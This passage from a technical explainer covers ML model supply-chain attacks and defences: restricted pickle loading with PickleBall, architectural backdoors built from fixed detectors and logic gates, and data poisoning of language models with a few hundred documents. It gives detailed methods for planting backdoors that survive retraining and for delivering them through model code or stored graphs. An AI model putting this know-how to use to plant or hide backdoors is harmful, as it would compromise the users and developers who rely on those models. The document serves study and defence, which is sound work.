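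The user then loads the model with PickleBall's modified version of Python's pickle module, which enforces the policy. When a file imports something the policy doesn't permit, the module substitutes a harmless placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Many models contain leftover training details that aren't needed afterwards, and the placeholders let these models load anyway.

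Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 models labelled malicious. PickleBall blocked all 84, but Qin and colleagues later found that one of these was harmless, so it blocked 83 attacks and raised one extra false alarm. PickleBall loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models (79.8%), compared with 157 (62.3%) for PyTorch's loader.

| Library | Purpose | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
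|---|---|---|---|---|
| flair | Text analysis | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote | Audio processing | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | Detecting objects in pictures | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 | Detecting objects in pictures | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS | Turning text into speech | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 11 other libraries | Various | 149 | 149 | 149 |

For most libraries, then, PickleBall is no more compatible than the loader PyTorch users already have. Its whole gain comes from the libraries in the first four rows. Kellas and colleagues had edited the source code of all four by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, because their analysis tool couldn't read some features of Python. They expect better tools to make these edits unnecessary, but for now anyone who wants a policy for another library may have to make similar ones.

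Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds and is only necessary when the library changes. Enforcing the policy made unpickling 2.62% slower on average. The slowdown would be larger for most users, because the comparison was with a version of the pickle machine written in Python, and Python normally uses a faster one written in C.

### Why PickleBall refuses harmless models

YOLO models account for 44 of the 51 failures. Kellas and colleagues attribute these to inconsistent class names. For example, the policy might permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv`, while the same class appears in the model file as `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead blame the customised or risky callables that YOLO models use, such as `getattr`.

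Both explanations could be right for different files, but they need different fixes. A developer can fix a naming mismatch by telling PickleBall that the two names refer to the same class. Permitting `getattr` would give attackers a way around the policy. If many of the YOLO failures come from `getattr`, better source code analysis won't fix them, and the library's developers would have to save their models differently.

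The other seven failures had three causes. Three PyAnnote models and one flair model used objects that somebody had attached after creating the model, so the class definition didn't include them. Another PyAnnote model needed a callable from an old version of the library. Two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but then opened a second pickle file while producing speech, which PickleBall blocked. The table counts these two as successes for PyTorch's loader because that loader's test ended once the model had loaded.

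### Attacks that use only permitted callables

An allowlist controls which functions a file can call, but the attacker still chooses the arguments and the order of the calls. In a code-reuse attack, the attacker combines permitted functions to do something harmful. For example, a policy might permit one function that reads files and another that writes them, since each may be necessary for some model. An attacker could use the two together to copy a password file or overwrite a program.

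PickleBall's policies permit more imports and calls than the models need, and such an attack could use the excess. The harmless YOLOv11 models imported 63 different callables and called 11, while the policy let files import 1,816 and call 61. The separate limit on calls is therefore important, since an attacker can do much less with a class that the file may import but not call.

Kellas and colleagues knew of no code-reuse attack against PickleBall or PyTorch's loader, and Qin and colleagues report that nobody has found one that works with PyTorch's allowlist. This is encouraging, but few people have looked. Earlier researchers defeated other restricted pickle loaders by finding mistakes in the loaders' code. Against well-written loaders, their method was to inspect the allowlist by hand. Liu and colleagues automated the search for functions useful to attackers, but used it to get past scanners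 and did not try it on allowlists.

### How common pickle files still are

Surveys of Hugging Face give very different figures for the share of popular repositories that still contain pickle files.

| Survey | Repositories counted | How the researchers identified pickle files | Share with pickle files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | 16,661 of any age, with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 | File extension | 44.9% |
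| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026, with more than 1,000 monthly downloads | File extension, then a scan result or a separate check | 9.3% |

The surveys that put pickle's share at 44.9% and, about a year later, 9.3% covered different sets of models, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the change in pickle's share. The first survey included models uploaded before safetensors existed, many of which are still popular. The second left out everything created before July 2025. An image classifier from 2021 that people still download every day counts in the first figure but not in the second, even if its pickle file is still there.

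Suppose Hugging Face had 20,000 popular repositories, half of them new and half old. If 9.3% of the new ones and 60% of the old ones contained pickle files, about 35% of all 20,000 would contain them. A user who downloads older, well-established models would encounter pickle files far more than 9.3% of the time.

The methods also differ, though this probably matters less. Kellas and colleagues relied on extensions such as .bin, which other kinds of files can also use. Qin and colleagues checked the uncertain cases and excluded 580 of 10,125 suspected files, which is too few to explain much of the gap. They also searched for more extensions, which should have raised their figure.

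The second survey shows that most new popular repositories no longer use pickle. A supporter quoted in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* calls safetensors a de facto standard for sharing models with public weights, and the 9.3% figure is consistent with that claim.

### Conversion and leftover pickle copies

Converting a pickle file to safetensors produces a safe file, but the pickle file has to be loaded first, and any attack it contains runs on the machine that does the conversion. The conversion script that Dahlgren and colleagues examined used PyTorch's unrestricted loading, and its documentation described the resulting file as safe without mentioning this danger. Hugging Face added a warning and a request for confirmation. Anyone converting a stranger's model should use the weights-only loader on an up-to-date version of PyTorch,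 preferably on an isolated machine.

Models that the weights-only loader refuses are harder to convert. Safetensors stores only named arrays and a little text, so it cannot hold the custom Python objects in a flair or YOLO model. Each library's developers would have to save the information about those objects in a separate settings file and write code that rebuilds them from it.

Even after a successful conversion, uploaders often keep the pickle file so that older programs still work. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, compared with more than 400 million for those with only pickle. These figures don't show which file people loaded, and older scripts may open the pickle copy.

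People also add new pickle files alongside safe ones. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish their main language models in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions, uploaded by other people, that included a pickle file of training settings, which isn't needed to run the model. Users can avoid this file, and any leftover pickle copy of the weights, by downloading only the safetensors and configuration files and setting the loader to accept only safetensors weights.

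## How an architectural backdoor works

Safetensors and restricted loaders can stop a model file from running an attacker's code, but they don't stop an architectural backdoor in a network the user has accepted, because the backdoor consists only of arithmetic operations.

### Detector, path and point of change

An architectural backdoor has three parts: a detector for the trigger, a path that carries the detector's signal through or around the network, and a later point where the signal changes the result.

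HiddenLayer built a simple example in October 2024 by editing the stored computational graph of a ResNet image classifier. It added a detector that checked the picture for pure red pixels and a separate branch that carried the detector's signal past all of ResNet's layers to the final class scores. There, an extra operation tipped the result towards one class. When the researchers put a red square in the corner of 11 test photographs, the altered classifier labelled all of them "tench", a kind of fish. The original classifier labelled the same 11 pictures correctly, so the red square alone did not cause the mistakes.

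### The checkerboard detector

Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the first backdoor of this kind in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022). Their example uses a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that takes pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. AlexNet's convolutional layers extract visual features, and its fully connected layers turn these into class scores. Between them, a pooling layer averages neighbouring values to shrink the features to a 6 by 6 grid. The researchers replaced this layer with one that also receives the original picture, runs a detector on it and adds the detector's output to the features.

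Their first detector looked for a 3 by 3 block of white pixels, which many innocent pictures contain. The improved one looks for white and black pixels in the same 3 by 3 region:

A = avgpool((e^(β·img) − δ)^α) × avgpool((e^(−β·img) − δ)^α)

Here img is a pixel's brightness, from −1 for black to 1 for white, and avgpool takes the average over a 3 by 3 region. The attacker chooses β, δ and α. Bober-Irizar and colleagues used β = 1, δ = 1 and α = 10 for the first detector, and the same values illustrate how the improved one works.

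In the first average, a white pixel contributes (e − 1)^10, or about 224, a black pixel contributes about 0.01, and a mid-grey pixel contributes 0. The second average reverses the sign of the brightness, so black pixels contribute about 224 and white pixels about 0.01. The detector multiplies the two averages, so the score is high only if the region has both black and white pixels.

| 3 by 3 region | First average (white) | Second average (black) | Score A |
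|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, 5 white and 4 black pixels | 124.6 | 99.7 | about 12,400 |
| All white | 224.4 | 0.01 | about 2.3 |
| All black | 0.01 | 224.4 | about 2.3 |
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard at 90% of full contrast | 24.4 | 19.5 | about 480 |
| One white column beside two black ones | 74.8 | 149.6 | about 11,200 |

The published formula is ambiguous about whether the detector applies the power α before or after averaging, but the detector only works if the power comes first. If the averaging came first, white and black pixels would mostly cancel out, and the checkerboard would score about 0.000003, far below the 2.3 of a plain white region.

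The last two rows of the table show that a slight loss of contrast cuts the score by 96%, while a sharp edge between pure black and pure white scores almost as high as the checkerboard. The soft shadows and highlights of an ordinary photograph therefore rarely set off the detector. But because the formula ignores how the pixels are arranged, printed text or a black-and-white sign could activate the backdoor by accident.

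In the published test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the best backdoored network classified 80.2% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for an unmodified one. With the checkerboard in the corner, the backdoored network's accuracy fell to 10.0%, the same as random guessing.

### What the backdoor needs to survive training

Bober-Irizar and colleagues assume that the attacker controls only the network's definition. The user may throw away the attacker's weights and train new ones, so the backdoor has to work with weights the attacker has never seen. The researchers derive three requirements from this constraint.

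The backdoor needs a direct route from the input to the output. The detector has to read the original picture because a few convolutional layers with unknown weights could change the checkerboard unpredictably. Even retraining a network on the same pictures can change the order of its filters. The detector's signal also has to bypass any later layers with learnable weights, because they could learn to cancel it.

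The 2022 version of the paper strictly required this direct route. The version published in 2023 relaxes the requirement, which is more consistent with the paper's experiments because the checkerboard signal passes through AlexNet's fully connected layers before it reaches the output. Those layers could learn to cancel the signal only if it appeared often during training, which is unlikely if the detector almost never fires on ordinary pictures.

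The detector should have no learnable parts, because training could change what it responds to. The checkerboard formula has none, since α, β and δ are fixed.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer also needs the architecture to treat the classes differently. Before training, an ordinary final layer treats them all alike, so the attacker can't predict which class a disturbance in the middle of the network will favour. In the 2022 version, Bober-Irizar and colleagues said that targeted attacks were impossible with their design. For the 2023 version, they added the signal to the score of one chosen class instead, and the attack succeeded every time, whichever class they chose. This makes the final layer look odd, so someone reading the architecture would notice it more easily.

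### Fixed logic for any trigger

The checkerboard formula detects one kind of pattern. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed how to build a detector for any pattern out of logic gates, which are operations that combine yes-or-no values written as 1 and 0.

Their basic building block is the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Ordinary network operations can imitate it:

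NAND(a, b) = sign(2 − a − b)

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and 0 for zero. If a and b are both 1, the expression in brackets is 0, so the result is 0. In the other three cases the expression is 1 or 2, so the result is 1. NAND gates alone are enough to build any logical function, so an attacker can build a detector for any combination of yes-or-no features.

In one small example, the backdoor activates only if the first four numbers in the input are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The gates have no learnable parameters, so training doesn't change what they compute. They can also be built without the sign function. Langford and colleagues searched combinations of four standard operations and found 1,067 that behave exactly like a NAND gate.

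A backdoor's detector can read any data whose meaning the attacker knows without knowing the weights. This includes the original picture and the network's class scores, because the attacker knows which class each score stands for. HiddenLayer used class scores to trigger a backdoor in a YOLO model. When YOLO recognised both a person and a cup, the backdoor deleted the person from the results. Anyone could activate it by holding a cup in front of the camera, without editing an image.

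### Twelve types

Langford and colleagues classify architectural backdoors into 12 types by combining two kinds of trigger detector, three kinds of signal path and two attacker goals.

An operator-based detector recognises the trigger solely through its choice of operations, such as a chain of pooling steps. A constant-based detector stores the trigger as fixed numbers in the graph and compares the input with them.

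A separate path carries the signal around the network's normal layers, as in HiddenLayer's ResNet. A shared path carries it through those layers as part of the ordinary data. An interleaved path passes through some layers, skips others, and contains several partial detectors. A targeted backdoor makes the network give an answer the attacker chose, while an untargeted one only makes it fail.

Langford and colleagues built each of the 12 types into a ResNet-18 classifier and trained it on CIFAR-10. Every backdoor worked on all triggered pictures and left the accuracy on ordinary pictures unchanged. The table shows how much each one slowed the network and how many lines it added to the code that defines the architecture.

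| Path | Goal | Operator-based detector | Constant-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Targeted | 6.0% slower, 7 lines | 4.6% slower, 8 lines |
| Separate | Untargeted | 5.4% slower, 6 lines | 4.3% slower, 9 lines |
| Shared | Targeted | 11,380% slower, over 100 lines | 4.5% slower, over 100 lines |
| Shared | Untargeted | 3.5% slower, 6 lines | 4.4% slower, 8 lines |
| Interleaved | Targeted | 7.7% slower, 20 lines | 6.2% slower, 16 lines |
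| Interleaved | Untargeted | 8.0% slower, 22 lines | 6.4% slower, 15 lines |

Langford and colleagues report median increases of 9 lines of code and 5.4% in running time. Each figure is the sixth-lowest of 12 values. The usual median, halfway between the sixth and seventh, would be 12 lines and 5.7%.

Targeted backdoors on a shared path are the hardest to build because the signal has to pass through the network's own layers and still produce the chosen class. The attacker must therefore make the data inside the network resemble that class, which gets harder as the images become more varied. By contrast, destroying the data takes only a few operations.

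A slowdown of around 5% is hard to notice without a clean copy of the same network for comparison. The slowdown may be smaller in large models. Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, measured a slowdown of 1.2% after adding a backdoor to two language models.

### Adding a backdoor to a trained network

If a detector outputs exactly zero on every ordinary picture, an attacker can also insert it into an already trained network, and the existing weights will work as well as before. To test less precise detectors, Langford and colleagues trained a clean ResNet-18 to 92.96% accuracy, then loaded its weights into backdoored versions of the architecture whose detectors gave small false signals on ordinary pictures.

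No version lost noticeable accuracy when the average false signal was 0.001 or 0.01. At 0.1, the accuracy of a shared-path version fell to 90.76%, while that of a separate-path version stayed at 92.96%. An attacker can usually push a weak detector's false signals towards zero by rescaling its output and raising it to a high power.

A perfect detector doesn't affect training either, provided the trigger never appears in the training data. When Langford and colleagues trained clean and backdoored networks from the same random starting point, the final weights were identical bit for bit, so inspecting them could not have revealed which network had the backdoor.

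### Why training cannot remove it

Langford and colleagues argue that some architectural backdoors survive any amount of training, whatever weights result. Let f(x) be the list of class scores that the clean network gives for an input x, and let d(x) be a detector that gives the value v whenever the trigger is present. The attacker first sharpens the detector into d*, which should be 1 for the trigger and 0 for everything else. Their formula for this simplifies to:

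d*(x) = (1 − |d(x) − v|)^α

Suppose v is 1. A triggered picture gives d* = 1 exactly. A picture that comes close, with a detector value of 0.9, gives 0.35 if α is 10, but only 0.00003 if α is 100. The backdoored network then multiplies its scores by a switch:

f*(x) = f(x) × (1 − d*(x))

The switch is 1, or very nearly 1, when the trigger is absent, so the network gives its normal scores. The trigger sets the switch to 0, and multiplying f(x) by 0 makes every score 0. No choice of weights can change this, because the weights affect only f(x).

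Training on pictures that contain the trigger doesn't help either. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight would improve the output. The output for a triggered picture is zero whatever the weights are, so these pictures don't change the weights.

The mathematics is sound, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The detector gives exactly v for every triggered input and rarely gives a value near v for anything else. Its other values must also stay within 2 of v, a condition that Langford and colleagues do not mention. If v is 1 and the detector gives 4, d* becomes 2^α (for an even α), which would wreck the network's answers on ordinary pictures.
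- Training cannot change the detector or the data it reads. A detector placed after learnable layers would not qualify.
- The trigger reaches the detector intact. A user who changes how software resizes a picture or rescales its colours may stop the detector from recognising the trigger.
- The user changes only the weights, and leaves the architecture alone.

People who adapt a model to a new task often violate the last assumption by replacing the final layer. If the multiplication was part of the old final layer, this removes the backdoor. If the multiplication comes earlier, the new layer receives only zeros for any triggered picture, so it gives the same answer for all of them. Training could change that answer but could not recover what the picture showed.

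Setting all the scores to zero disables the classifier but doesn't let the attacker choose its answer, because no class is ahead of the others. For a targeted attack, the network would also have to add scores chosen by the attacker whenever the switch is 0. The same reasoning would apply, because those scores would be fixed and training could not change them.

The checkerboard backdoor isn't guaranteed to survive retraining, although it did in experiments. Its signal disturbs the data in the middle of the network, and the layers after that point could in principle learn to compensate.

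### Architectural backdoors tied to particular weights

Some newer backdoors alter the architecture but also depend on the weights. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, built one for models that work with both pictures and text. The detector compares each token z, the number that stands for a piece of text, with the trigger's number τ:

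T = the largest value of σ(100 × (0.5 − |z − τ|)) over all tokens

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A matching token gives σ(50), almost exactly 1. Any other token differs from τ by at least 1 and gives at most σ(−50), practically 0. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't affect the detector because it has no learnable parts and the token numbers come from the tokenizer.

When T is 1, the network adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the data at one of its layers. To calculate the vector, Briglia and colleagues ran two sets of prompts through the trained model, one with the behaviour they wanted and one without, and took the difference between the average internal values for each set. For one attack, 32 pairs of prompts were enough to calculate a vector that made the model refuse harmless questions. Another vector could make a model identify cars of other makes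 as BMWs.

The vector has this effect only because of what the internal values represent in that particular model. If someone trained the same architecture from scratch, the values would represent something else, so the detector would still fire but the old vector would probably not produce the behaviour the attacker wanted.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor whose trigger detector depends on the model's weights. The detector adds up some of a language model's internal values and compares the total with a number the attacker obtained by running the trigger through the trained model. Further training could change that total enough that the detector would miss the trigger.

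Schulz and colleagues also used a vector calculated from a trained model, and they did not test whether their backdoor survives fine-tuning. The argument that architectural backdoors survive such training therefore doesn't cover every backdoor that researchers call architectural.

### How the backdoor reaches the user

An attacker can deliver an altered architecture through copied code. Many engineers take the definition of a well-known network from someone else's project and train it on their own data. Versions of the same network often differ slightly, so a few unfamiliar lines may not look suspicious. PyTorch's ResNet code, for example, is not identical to the original design. The attacker supplies no weights, and users may feel safe because they did all the training on their own machines.

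Langford and colleagues imagine a company that reads number plates on a private road. It downloads a model and fine-tunes it on its own pictures. A driver who often uses the road has uploaded that model with a backdoor that makes it report the wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate.

Attackers can also distribute the altered architecture as custom modules in a model repository. Briglia and colleagues put a backdoored version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, in a private Hugging Face repository. The user loads it like any other model with custom code, by setting `trust_remote_code` to true. Popular models from Microsoft and Salesforce require the same setting, so the requirement alone does not suggest a backdoor. Attackers can instead offer the code as an ordinary Python package, such as a supposedly faster version of a known model. The package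 may be installed automatically because another project depends on it.

An attacker whose Python code runs on the user's machine could do much more than plant a backdoor. But an architectural backdoor contains no suspicious calls for a careful user to find, and it can outlast the Python code. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) wrote a backdoor into a PyTorch person-detection model, then converted the model to ONNX and then to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast inference. The backdoor still worked after both conversions.

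An attacker can add a backdoor to a stored graph without any Python code. Küchler and colleagues inserted a backdoor directly into the ONNX version of a language model. It added 19 operations to a graph of more than 4,000, and 8 KB to the 5.7 GB model. HiddenLayer says the same approach works for any format that stores a graph, including those of TensorFlow, Apple's CoreML and Intel's OpenVINO.

A file that contains only weights can't deliver an architectural backdoor. If an attacker stored a steering vector in a safetensors file under an invented name, the architecture in the user's installed library would have no operation that uses it.

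## How architectural backdoors differ from data poisoning

An attacker can plant a backdoor even in a file that contains only weights, by poisoning the training data or editing the weights directly. Further training can weaken or erase this kind of backdoor, but an architectural backdoor can survive complete retraining.

### Teaching a network a trigger

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the first backdoors in neural networks. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a trigger on each copy and changes its label to the answer the attacker wants. The network trains on both the originals and the copies. Since each copy differs from its original only in the trigger and the label, the network can get both right only by learning to respond to the trigger.

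Gu and colleagues also described a design much like an architectural backdoor, in which a second network detects the trigger and a final layer replaces the normal answer. They ruled it out because the victim in their scenario chooses the architecture. The victim sends it to an outside company for training and accepts the weights if they are accurate enough on a private set of test images. The attacker therefore has to build the trigger detector into the victim's network by changing only the weights.

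The first experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. It covered all 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, such as reading a 1 as a 5, with a separate network trained for each. On digits with the trigger, every network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.9% of the time. On ordinary digits, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a clean network, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. In another version, the network read every digit with the trigger as the next one up.

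The second experiment used photographs of American traffic signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90.3% of stop signs stamped with it as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

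After training, some parts of these networks responded only to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network, these were three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer. Gu and colleagues found them by comparing the network's internal values for pictures with and without the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

Someone who checks the training data might detect the attack from its wrong labels, but later attacks do not need them. Bober-Irizar and colleagues cite one method that poisons a model with correctly labelled examples, and another that leaves the examples unchanged and manipulates only the order in which the network sees them.

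### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a trained model can change its weights directly instead of using poisoned examples. In a method by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, which Bober-Irizar and colleagues call "handcrafted", the attacker finds neurons that can be repurposed without harming the model's normal accuracy, then alters their weights to create the backdoor. The attacker needs only a copy of the weights and a way to distribute the altered version, not access to the original training data or the company that trained the model.

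Even a defender with full access to a model may be unable to detect such edits. Childress and colleagues describe work by Goldwasser and others on backdoors whose edited weights no practical computation can tell apart from clean ones.

### How few documents can poison a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage. This made poisoning large language models look impractical, because larger models train on more text and even a tiny percentage would be a huge number of documents.

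The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through each model's training data.

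The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably damaged text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200 in every size of model.

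| Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |

An attacker might well be able to place that much text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical training dataset, which is more than 1,000 times the share in the second row. Because poisoned text can come from public sources like Wikipedia, an honest developer can publish a poisoned model without knowing it. The other two attacks require somebody to tamper with the model or the tools that process it.

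The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a task. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

These results show that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Models easily learn to produce gibberish, and nobody yet knows whether a subtler attack, such as making a coding agent misbehave in certain projects, would need more examples. A developer who filters nonsense out of the training text might remove these particular documents. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones, though nothing in the results suggests that larger models are less vulnerable.

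### The three kinds compared

| | Data poisoning | Direct weight editing | Architectural backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must control | Some of the training data | A copy of the trained weights that the victim will use | The architecture's code or stored graph, or a tool that converts it |
| Where the backdoor is | In the learned weights | In the learned weights | In the operations and connections |
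| Effect of fine-tuning on clean data | Often weakens it, sometimes slowly | Erased it almost at once in one test | None, if training can't change the detector or cancel its signal |
| Effect of retraining from scratch | Removes it, unless the new data is poisoned too | Removes it | None, under the same condition |
| Effect of switching to trusted architecture code | None | None | Removes it |
| How precisely the attacker can aim it | At any response the network can learn | Usually at a chosen class | Easily at making the network fail; a chosen answer takes more conspicuous changes |
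| What an inspector could see | Altered examples, if the training data is available | Differences from the original weights, if a clean copy exists | Extra operations in the code or graph |

The table doesn't cover architectural backdoors tied to particular weights, such as those that use a steering vector, which may not survive retraining.

This exception reflects a trade-off between precision and persistence. Poisoned examples can teach a network responses that would be very hard to write as a fixed formula, such as answering in German. HiddenLayer notes that an architectural backdoor that doesn't depend on the weights could still make some precise changes, such as changing every answer of "cat" to "dog" or replacing particular tokens in a language model's text. Subtler changes to the content of an answer usually need a backdoor tied to one trained model.

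Retraining also makes it harder to choose a target in advance. An attacker can build a backdoor that always selects the third class, but may not know what that class will be if the user retrains the network on a new set of pictures.

Triggers also differ in precision. An architectural detector made of logic gates responds to exactly the pattern its author specified, while a poisoned network has to learn from examples to distinguish the trigger from ordinary input. It can learn this quite well, as Souly and colleagues found when they gave their fine-tuned models phrases that resembled the trigger and the models mostly behaved normally.

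### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the three kinds of backdoor in three situations. Every attack was untargeted and used the same checkerboard trigger on VGG-11, an older image classifier design.

In the first test, the victim uses the attacker's model unchanged. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models on CIFAR-10. Among those with at least 75% accuracy on ordinary pictures, they kept the one whose performance the trigger reduced most. A real attacker could select a model the same way.

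| Attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| Data poisoning | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Edited weights | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

Poisoning and the architectural backdoor both reduced the classifier to about the level of random guessing, so an attacker whose victims never retrain has little reason to prefer an architectural backdoor. Editing the weights was the least effective attack on both measures, although it still left the classifier with a very poor score of 19.6%.

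The architectural backdoor lowered normal accuracy by 1.2 percentage points because its detector gave weak false signals on ordinary pictures. Langford and colleagues later used an exact detector in the same setting and got 81.4% accuracy on ordinary pictures and 10.0% with the trigger, so the loss is avoidable. They list the network in this test as AlexNet rather than VGG-11, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between attacks.

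The second test imitated a common way of reusing models. The attacker published a classifier for German traffic signs, trained on 19,829 pictures, and the victim fine-tuned it on 3,158 pictures of Belgian signs. The edited-weight backdoor disappeared after one epoch, a single pass through the Belgian pictures. The poisoned network lost its backdoor gradually over many epochs. The architectural backdoor remained active throughout.

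The architecturally backdoored network's accuracy on triggered pictures fluctuated during fine-tuning. At any given moment the network gave the same answer for every triggered picture, but that answer changed with the weights. If the answer was "stop", for example, the network would classify all triggered pictures of stop signs correctly. The attacker could therefore rely on the classifier to fail but couldn't predict which mistake it would make.

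In the third test, the victim kept only the architecture. The attacker trained each backdoored network on CIFAR-10, and the researchers checked that all three attacks worked more than 90% of the time. They then replaced the weights with random numbers and retrained the networks on photographs of 12 celebrities, repeating the experiment 50 times for each attack.

Because none of the attacker's weights remained, the trigger had no more effect on networks that had once contained poisoned or edited weights than on networks nobody had attacked. The architectural backdoor survived, and the trigger reduced the network's accuracy to that of random guessing. In the published example, the network labelled every triggered face "Will Smith".

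This last result is more informative, because the backdoor's signal passed through layers that could in principle have learned to cancel it. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs. On the faces, however, Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that the backdoor modestly reduced accuracy when the trigger was absent. In one example, the backdoored network's confidence in the correct name was only 37%, compared with 91% for a clean network.

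### When fine-tuning leaves a weight backdoor in place

Fine-tuning does not always remove a weight backdoor, although the Belgian test might suggest that it does. Gu and colleagues had already found a case where a poisoned backdoor partly survived. Their victim adapted the American traffic-sign network to Swedish signs by retraining only the fully connected layers at the end. This shortcut is popular because the features that the convolutional layers extract are useful for both tasks, but here it also left the neurons that detected the trigger unchanged.

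| Network adapted to Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| From a clean American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the poisoned network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the poisoned network, with trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

For the last row, the attacker multiplied the weights that feed the trigger neurons by 20 before publishing the poisoned network. An attacker can strengthen a backdoor against fine-tuning this way, but the network loses some normal accuracy. How much of a weight backdoor survives depends on which layers the user retrains, how long the user retrains them, and how the attacker made the backdoor.

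The evidence for language models is mixed. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training.

The researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive the full process that turns a newly trained language model into a safe assistant. They cite one earlier study in which backdoors that make a model produce gibberish did survive it, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another study, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they were not planted during initial training. Fine-tuning a language model from an untrusted source may therefore not remove a backdoor.

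### How far the retraining results reach

The three tests used small images (48 by 48 pixels for faces, 32 by 32 for the rest) and at most 12 classes, so they don't directly show how the attacks would affect language models or large image classifiers. The attacks only had to cause mistakes, which is easier than producing a chosen answer. However, the class-targeted version from 2023 also worked every time after retraining on CIFAR-10.

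Childress and colleagues credit Langford and colleagues with a much larger test, in which an architectural backdoor remained highly effective after clean retraining on ImageNet. The 2024 version of the Langford paper contains no such experiment and takes its success rates from CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet claim is weak support for the idea that these backdoors survive retraining in larger networks. The mathematical argument in the previous section is better support because it applies to networks of any size.

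### Replacing the architecture instead of the weights

An architectural backdoor is more likely than a poisoned one to survive retraining, but less likely to survive when the user keeps the weights and changes the code. Suppose one stranger uploads a ResNet classifier trained on poisoned pictures, and another uploads one with a hidden branch added to its code. If a company loads both sets of weights into the ResNet class from the Transformers library, which has no hidden branch, the architectural backdoor is removed but the poisoned one remains, because it is stored in the weights.

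The first model still responds to its trigger because its weights contain the detector, and the library's layers use those weights just as the attacker's copy did. The second model becomes an ordinary classifier because its weights never contained a backdoor. If the company instead kept the code and trained new weights on its own clean pictures, the first backdoor would disappear and the second would survive.

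Replacing the code takes far less compute than retraining. It also doesn't reduce the model's accuracy if the detector was exact, because the trained weights are then identical to those of a clean network. If the detector was imprecise, the weights may have adapted to its false signals, and the model could lose a little accuracy when run with trusted code.

Almost no one who downloads a large language model can afford to train one from scratch, so these users would find a weight backdoor harder to remove than an architectural one, even though architectural backdoors look more durable in experiments on small networks. Most of these users also load models with a library's own architecture, which leaves an attacker few ways to deliver an architectural backdoor.

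Architectural backdoors survive retraining, which matters most to people who copy a stranger's model code and train it from scratch on their own data, since doing so already discards any backdoor in the weights. The easy remedy is to replace the code with a trusted version of the same architecture, but a new design may not have one. In that case, they have to inspect the stranger's code or not use it.

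## Backdoors that leak data between users of one server

The backdoors described so far change the model's answer to an input that contains the trigger. On a shared server, an architectural backdoor can also let an attacker who sends the trigger read or change the answers to other users' ordinary requests that the server is processing at the same time.

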